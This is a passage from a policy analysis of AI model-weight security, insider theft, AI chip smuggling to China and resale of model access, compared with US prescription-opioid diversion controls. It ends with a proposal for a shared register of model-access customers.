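Many researchers need to work closely with the weights, for example to study how a model reaches an answer or to retrain it for a test. If 200 researchers each made two requests a day and an approver spent five minutes on each request, approvals would take about 33 hours of staff time a day. Approvers under that pressure would soon stop reading the requests.

RAND proposes letting most people use the weights through a restricted interface. A researcher could run an experiment and receive the results without being able to copy the model, so only a few engineers would need full access. This works for routine experiments but can obstruct new kinds, because someone has to extend the interface first. It may hinder safety researchers more than product teams, since safety researchers more often need to look inside a model in ways nobody has planned for.

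### Suspicion of foreign staff

Nationality would be a poor test of whom to trust, though Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals and their cases may encourage companies to distrust Chinese colleagues in general. A rule like the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would not have stopped Ding, because the order exempted US permanent residents and Ding became one in 2021, before the first upload. Such a rule would also have excluded many honest foreign engineers, whom American AI companies would struggle to replace.

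Employees' behaviour is better evidence of insider risk than their nationality. Google restricted network access for any employee who travelled to China, North Korea or Iran, regardless of nationality. DTEX's *What the Google AI theft case reveals about Chinese talent plans* (2026) lists warning signs from Ding's case, including a gradual build-up of sensitive files, uploads to personal accounts and undisclosed outside jobs. DTEX sells employee-monitoring software, so it has an interest in companies worrying about such signs, but it accepts that foreign research and business ties are not suspicious on their own and that none of the signs is conclusive.

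As with resold accounts, even a good monitor can flag many innocent people. In a company with 2,000 employees and one thief, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest staff produces about 20 false suspects. Investigators who already distrusted Chinese employees might then question them more harshly than the other employees flagged.

### Monitoring and safety concerns

The logs that reveal a thief can also reveal an employee collecting evidence that a model is dangerous. Both may open documents outside their usual work, save copies and contact outsiders. Ding told Google's investigator that the uploaded files were evidence of work done at Google, and an honest employee might give a similar explanation. Staff who expect managers to read every message may not raise concerns at all.

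In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But a company can take serious risks with a model without breaking any law, and the Act may not protect an employee who reports those risks.

Companies can reduce the conflict by monitoring weights much more strictly than documents. An employee who wants to warn a regulator may need a test result or an internal email, but rarely needs the weights themselves. A company could block all unapproved copying of weights and still give staff a private way to reach a regulator or an independent board member. It could also let security staff search an employee's messages only after a specific alert and with approval from someone outside that employee's chain of command.

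## How diversion of AI chips and prescription opioids compares

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, but smugglers have still brought in large numbers of them. Diversion of prescription opioids is an older problem, and since the 1970s federal rules have required American drug distributors to watch for orders that suggest the drugs are going to people with no medical need for them. Prosecutions and lawsuits have revealed far more about both kinds of diversion than about the trade in model access, so both offer some evidence about which controls work.

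### How restricted chips reach China

Exporters need a licence to send the restricted chips to China, so a smuggler has to convince a seller that the chips are going somewhere else. In most of the recent American cases, a shell company places the order and names a false end user, often in South-East Asia. The chips may then travel through a third country (transshipment), and someone repacks or relabels them before they go on to China.

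In late 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hsu's company, Hao Global, had virtually no assets and that more than $50 million in transfers tied to China paid for its purchases. According to The Wire China, Hsu ordered 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 chips from Lenovo for $55.6 million and falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. Commerce Department agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025.

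Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP says workers there relabelled chips with an invented brand name, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as adapters. The Justice Department alleges that another defendant discussed what false story to tell the authorities to get detained equipment released.

Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and the government seized more than $50 million worth, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. At about $23,000 each, the average price in the Lenovo order, those chips would have cost $41 million, roughly a quarter of the $160 million.

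In a much larger case, prosecutors say that insiders at the manufacturer helped a buyer lie. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 against three people: Wally Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker; a manager in its Taiwan office; and a broker, Willy Sun. The department doesn't name the company, but The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* says it is widely believed to be Super Micro. A firm in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the company in 2024 and 2025 and allegedly sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

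The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted proof that the buyer was the real end user, so the defendants allegedly gave them false documents. For inspections, they filled rented warehouses with thousands of nonworking dummy servers. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies. The stickers therefore couldn't show whether the real servers were there, and an inspector would have had to switch the servers on and read the chips' identities electronically to find out.

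Commerce had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public, according to Epoch AI. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

Smaller cases suggest that sellers could sometimes have detected false claims about the end user from the payments. The House committee describes a California company, ALX Solutions, that allegedly sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from the stated end users. Another group used a Florida property company as its front and received $3.89 million in transfers from China. An order for AI chips from a property company should also prompt questions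 from the seller.

### Estimates of the number smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI counts in H100 equivalents because newer chips are more powerful, so the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case count as about 141,000.

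Epoch AI worked out the total in two ways and combined the results. For the supply side, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then allowed for allegations that may be wrong and for smuggling that nobody has reported. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = (alleged chips × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling that becomes public

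The last figure is mostly a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table shows the totals if 150,000 of the alleged chips arrived, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Share of smuggling that becomes public | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 188,000 |

These totals are close to Epoch AI's results for this method, a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI used a middle value of about 25%, based partly on evidence of how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the top of its range for this rate as 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote.

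Nearly 90% of the chips allegedly diverted come from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled but allows that none may have been. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it.

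For the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, the median estimate was 700,000 chips. The two methods' estimates overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but the methods rely on some of the same cases.

Two other estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but compatible with it. CNAS (2025) estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI also borrowed much of its demand-side method from CNAS, so the three estimates are not independent.

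What counts as chip smuggling has also changed. Lau and colleagues write that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped shipping its H200 chips to China.

### Checking where a chip is

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider push on export compliance. The software estimates a chip's location from server-reported data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

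The delay works as a test because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a response from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can only slow a response down. The test requires proof that the response came from that particular chip, for example through a secret key built into it. It would also need finer timing in northern Vietnam, which borders China.

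A smuggler can disconnect the chip, so a loss of contact is the useful warning sign. Someone then has to visit the data centre, and Nvidia plans physical checks after delivery. But the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

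Congress may soon require such checks by law. In March 2026 a House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, in a version that did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December congressional leaders cleared a version for the annual defence bill that would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That version was not yet law as of 5 December. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

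In May the Senate passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, under which insiders who report smuggling could receive 10–30% of any resulting fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The reward might have appealed to one of the warehouse workers who relabelled chips in Hsu's case.

Arms exports show how much to expect from physical inspections. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks whether privately sold American weapons are going to the buyers named on the licence, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme does the same for government sales. The State Department's annual reports have often classed around a fifth to a quarter of completed Blue Lantern checks as unfavourable. This share is not a detection rate, because officials pick the riskiest-looking sales and an unfavourable result can mean poor record-keeping. Neither department publishes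 an estimate of the diversion it misses. Serial numbers help only if someone keeps checking them, and in January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of closely tracked weapons sent to Ukraine.

### Opioid orders and the pharmacy in Kermit

Only companies registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) may distribute prescription opioids in the United States, and they may sell only to registered buyers such as pharmacies and hospitals. A federal regulation requires each distributor to run a system that identifies suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. The regulation defines suspicious orders as those that are unusual in size or frequency or that deviate substantially from a normal pattern.

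Manufacturers and distributors also report their opioid sales to a DEA database called ARCOS. The DEA could therefore add up what each pharmacy bought from all its suppliers, while a distributor could see only its own sales. If three distributors each flag pharmacies that order more than 8,000 pills a month, a pharmacy can buy 7,900 from each, or 23,700 in total, without being flagged.

In Kermit, West Virginia, the orders were so large that a distributor could have seen they were suspicious without anyone else's data. The *Charleston Gazette-Mail* reported in 2016 that distributors had sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy, Sav-Rite, in this town of 392 people. That is about 11,500 pills a year for each resident, or 31 a day. Most of the pills went to people from elsewhere, some of whom drove in from other states.

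In *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), the House Energy and Commerce Committee found that McKesson, one of the country's three largest distributors, shipped Sav-Rite an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day in 2007. Under McKesson's monitoring programme that year, more than 8,000 pills a month should have triggered a review, and Sav-Rite received about 36 times that many. Federal agents raided Sav-Rite in 2009, and its owner later received a six-month prison sentence.

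### Why distributors kept shipping

A distributor that refused an order lost the revenue and could expect the pharmacy to buy from a competitor. Distributors often raised a pharmacy's order threshold when the pharmacy asked for more. Some sent the DEA lists of unusually large orders only after they had shipped the orders. In letters in 2006 and 2007, the DEA reminded distributors that reporting a suspicious order did not entitle them to fill it.

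The companies replied that licensed doctors had written the prescriptions and registered pharmacies had placed the orders. They also pointed out that the DEA set the yearly limit on how many opioids manufacturers could produce, and had raised it year after year. This defence is partly convincing, since a distributor never meets the patients and can't judge whether a prescription is justified. But it hardly explains the orders from Kermit, which anyone could have compared with the town's population.

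Penalties were too small to deter opioid distributors. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 over claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017 over similar claims. The second payment was less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue, though it was a larger share of profit because drug distribution has thin margins.

The DEA had the shipment records all along but made poor use of them. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the agency had been slow to respond to the epidemic, and that its central database of suspicious orders held reports from only eight companies. Most distributors sent theirs to local field offices instead. The evidence existed long before anyone looked at it, as did the log of Linwei Ding's uploads at Google.

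### What courts held and what the settlements changed

In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a distributor must report a suspicious order and either refuse to ship it or hold it until it has investigated and removed the suspicion. The court also accepted that a single warning sign, such as unusual size, can make an order suspicious.

Courts have disagreed about whether distributors also owe money to the communities harmed. In 2022 a federal judge rejected a claim by the city of Huntington, West Virginia, and its county against the three largest distributors, finding that doctors' prescribing had driven the volume of pills and that the state's public nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. An appeals court reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back. Criminal cases have been rare, but in 2022 a jury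 convicted the former head of a smaller distributor, Rochester Drug Co-operative, who was sentenced to 27 months in prison.

The three largest distributors had by then agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle with most states and local governments. Under the settlement, they must stop and report suspicious orders. They may not base sales staff's pay on opioid sales or let sales staff influence decisions about suspicious orders. An independent clearinghouse combines the three companies' data so that each can see how much a pharmacy buys in total. Congress had already told the DEA in 2018 to show distributors how many other companies supply a pharmacy and how much they send it.

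The stricter limits hurt some patients. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that distributors were cutting off or limiting pharmacies that had reached secret thresholds, and that some people could not fill prescriptions for pain, anxiety or attention disorders. The pharmacies often didn't know their thresholds, because the settlement discourages distributors from revealing them to customers who might then order just below them. AI companies also keep their detection criteria secret to prevent evasion, which similarly makes it hard for lawful customers to avoid false alarms.

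### The three goods point by point

| | AI chips | Opioid pills | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the seller count and number it? | Yes, each chip | Yes, by the bottle | Yes, each request, but not each user |
| Does it run out? | Only after years of use | After one use | Yes, when the account closes |
| Who sees its final use? | The data centre that runs it | Nobody after the pharmacy | The provider |
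| Can the seller recall it? | No | No | Yes, except answers already given |
| Who has to cooperate? | A few chip designers, several server makers, many resellers | Three large distributors and many small ones | A few developers, the cloud companies, aggregators |
| What does the diverted good cost? | Up to twice the official price | Several times the pharmacy price | Usually far less than the official price |
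| Who profits from looking away? | Server makers and resellers | Distributors and pharmacies | Whoever is paid by the request |

Chip and drug sellers normally know who took delivery but not what happened next, whereas a model provider can read what the user of a relay asks for but doesn't know who that user is. American officials learned from other sources that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia chips, and the House committee quotes one official who expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of which chips it had used. If DeepSeek had rented a hosted model instead, the provider would have had its prompts.

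Diverting pills or model access requires constant resupply. Sav-Rite had to order pills every few days, which gave its suppliers hundreds of chances to refuse. A relay needs the provider to answer every request, whether or not the provider knows it is serving a relay. A chip smuggler has to deceive the seller only once per chip, and the buyer can then use the chip for years. The chip seller therefore has to make the right decision before shipping, while a model provider can accept a doubtful customer and monitor that customer's use.

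But the opioid test of "unusual size" works less well for tokens. A person can take only so many pills, and a town's population is public. Nobody knows how many tokens a person ought to use, and one programmer running several agents can use as many tokens as a thousand casual users. Singapore's unusually high use of Claude per person resembles Kermit's pills per resident, but well-paid programmers could explain much of Singapore's use. The other two tests work better for tokens. A prompt template shared across accounts is a departure from normal patterns, and so are many accounts that start and stop together.

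### What the price reveals

Smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In one case, a broker sold about $50 million worth of servers for $103 million. Smugglers charge more because they have to buy every chip, pay for shell companies and freight, and take on the risk. Diverted opioids sell for more than the pharmacy price for much the same reasons.

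Relays also have costs and risks, yet they usually charge less than the official price. They can do this only if their accounts cost them very little or they deliver a cheaper model. A chip offered at 80% off would probably be fake, broken or stolen. A premium shows that controls have made a good scarce, so a rise in relay prices would be better evidence that controls work than a count of closed accounts. By that measure, chip controls have partly worked, even if hundreds of thousands of chips got through.

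### Who gains from not looking

Server makers earn the same money whether a buyer keeps the servers or sends them to China. The House committee argues that low caps on civil penalties give exporters little reason to check their customers carefully. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia's new checks came after the Super Micro indictment, the Megaspeed inquiry and months of pressure from Congress.

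A model developer's interest is more mixed. Suppose a relay uses a $200 plan to get usage worth $4,000 at official API prices, and serving it costs the developer a tenth of that. The developer spends $400 and loses $200, so it has a financial reason to close the account even if it doesn't care who the customers are. If the relay pays the official API price instead, the developer makes money from it. Distillation gives the developer a reason to object even then, since the customer may become a competitor.

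Cloud companies have less to lose. CNAS notes that they don't depend on any one model staying ahead and also host open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Aggregators earn more when they handle more requests. Their position is closest to that of the drug distributors, which also sold other companies' products and were paid by volume. A cloud company could easily adapt the settlement's ban on linking sales staff's pay to opioid volumes by keeping its sales team out of decisions about suspicious AI customers.

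Few enough companies are involved for cooperation to be practical, but one careless seller can undo much of the others' work. Relays have wholesalers too. According to the House committee, a Chinese business, Chatfire, supplies access to more than 70 smaller relays and handles over $1 million of API usage a day. Closing Chatfire's accounts would disrupt many sellers at once, as cutting off a large pharmacy does, but only until Chatfire got new ones.

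### Where the comparison breaks down

A provider can cut off an account in seconds, so a relay caught after a week loses its access from then on. Distributors can't get back the pills they have already shipped to a pharmacy, and chip makers have no general way to disable chips they have sold. Inspecting hardware abroad is also difficult. A letter from lawmakers, quoted by the House committee, says that visits to inspect chipmaking machines already in China need the Chinese authorities' permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort. Because access to a model is easier to withdraw, the failures of chip and opioid controls don't show that controls on model access must fail.

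Speed matters less when a single answer does the damage, because the user keeps a working exploit or a useful training example after the account closes. For those requests, the rule in the *Masters* case fits better than watching and waiting. Under that rule, the provider would hold the answer until someone had resolved the suspicion. Providers already withhold answers automatically when a filter blocks a request, though they can't investigate each one by hand.

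New accounts are also much easier to get than new pharmacies. A pharmacy needs a licence, a building and a DEA registration, so closing one removes a source of supply that is hard to replace. Cutting off a relay's account does less to reduce supply, because the relay may need only an email address and a payment card to open another within minutes.

Stolen weights are worse than diverted chips or pills because the thief can make as many copies as they like and give them away without losing their own. Running the copies still requires hardware, but at 13 chips for each copy of a 1-terabyte model, even the 1,776 chips from the Hao Global case could run 136 copies at once. Limits on chips therefore reduce the damage from stolen weights but don't prevent it.

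### A shared register for model access

AI has no counterpart to ARCOS. Developers share some signs of suspicious accounts, but nobody collects records of every provider's sales to each customer. A government plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, and in April 2026 the House committee was still asking Congress to authorise and fund it. The centre would handle warnings about threats but would not keep a full record of who buys what.

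A complete register would first need a way to recognise the same customer at two companies. Every pharmacy has a DEA registration number that all its suppliers use, but AI customers have email addresses and payment cards, which they can change. Companies could hash, or scramble, the passport numbers they collect in identity checks and compare the results, but a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a computer could quickly hash them all and recover the originals. A trusted body would therefore have to do the matching with a secret key.

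The register would work best for businesses, which have registration numbers and are few enough to check. It might reveal a company that spreads heavy use across OpenAI, Anthropic and two cloud platforms, as Sav-Rite could spread orders across distributors. It would do little about a relay that recruits 5,000 people to open one account each, because each account would look like a separate, small customer.

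The US Stored Communications Act generally bars the companies it covers from disclosing the content of customers' messages, and prompts probably count as content. But the act expressly lets a company give other customer records to anyone except a government body. A private register of account details would therefore face fewer legal obstacles than one run by the government, as ARCOS is. It is less clear whether a hashed prompt still counts as content, though CNAS wants official guidance that it does not.

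Contracts and foreign law add further limits. AWS would have to change its privacy promise to customers before contributing their prompts and answers. European data protection law accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary. A register of every customer would be hard to defend under that standard, but a list of only the accounts with evidence of resale would be easier.

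Competition law allows companies to share security warnings more readily than commercial data. CNAS cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and limited. Congress gave such sharing an antitrust exemption in 2015. Those rules don't clearly cover resale and distillation, which involve misuse of a paid service rather than a break-in. A register that showed OpenAI how much each of Anthropic's customers spends would raise far greater antitrust concerns, as would an agreement among providers to refuse the same customers.

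The 2018 opioid law suggests a way around the commercial problem. A provider could learn that a business has accounts with four other providers, two of which have found signs of resale, without learning which providers they are or what the business spends. Each provider would then decide for itself what to do.

Providers should not automatically cut off a customer because another provider has flagged them. If five providers have the same million customers and each wrongly flags 1,000 different people, 5,000 people each lose one service. If every provider also acts on the others' flags, all 5,000 lose all five services. Patients had a similar problem when they couldn't fill their prescriptions because their pharmacy had reached a limit it didn't know about. Customers would need to be able to see and correct their entry, though resellers could use the same right to find out when a provider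 had noticed them.

A register would also need someone responsible for reading it. ARCOS held records of the Kermit shipments for years, but the shipments continued. A body that receives reports from every provider could assign each serious match to a named investigator with a deadline, and publish how many were resolved in time. The whistleblower bill for chips would similarly require credible reports to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days.
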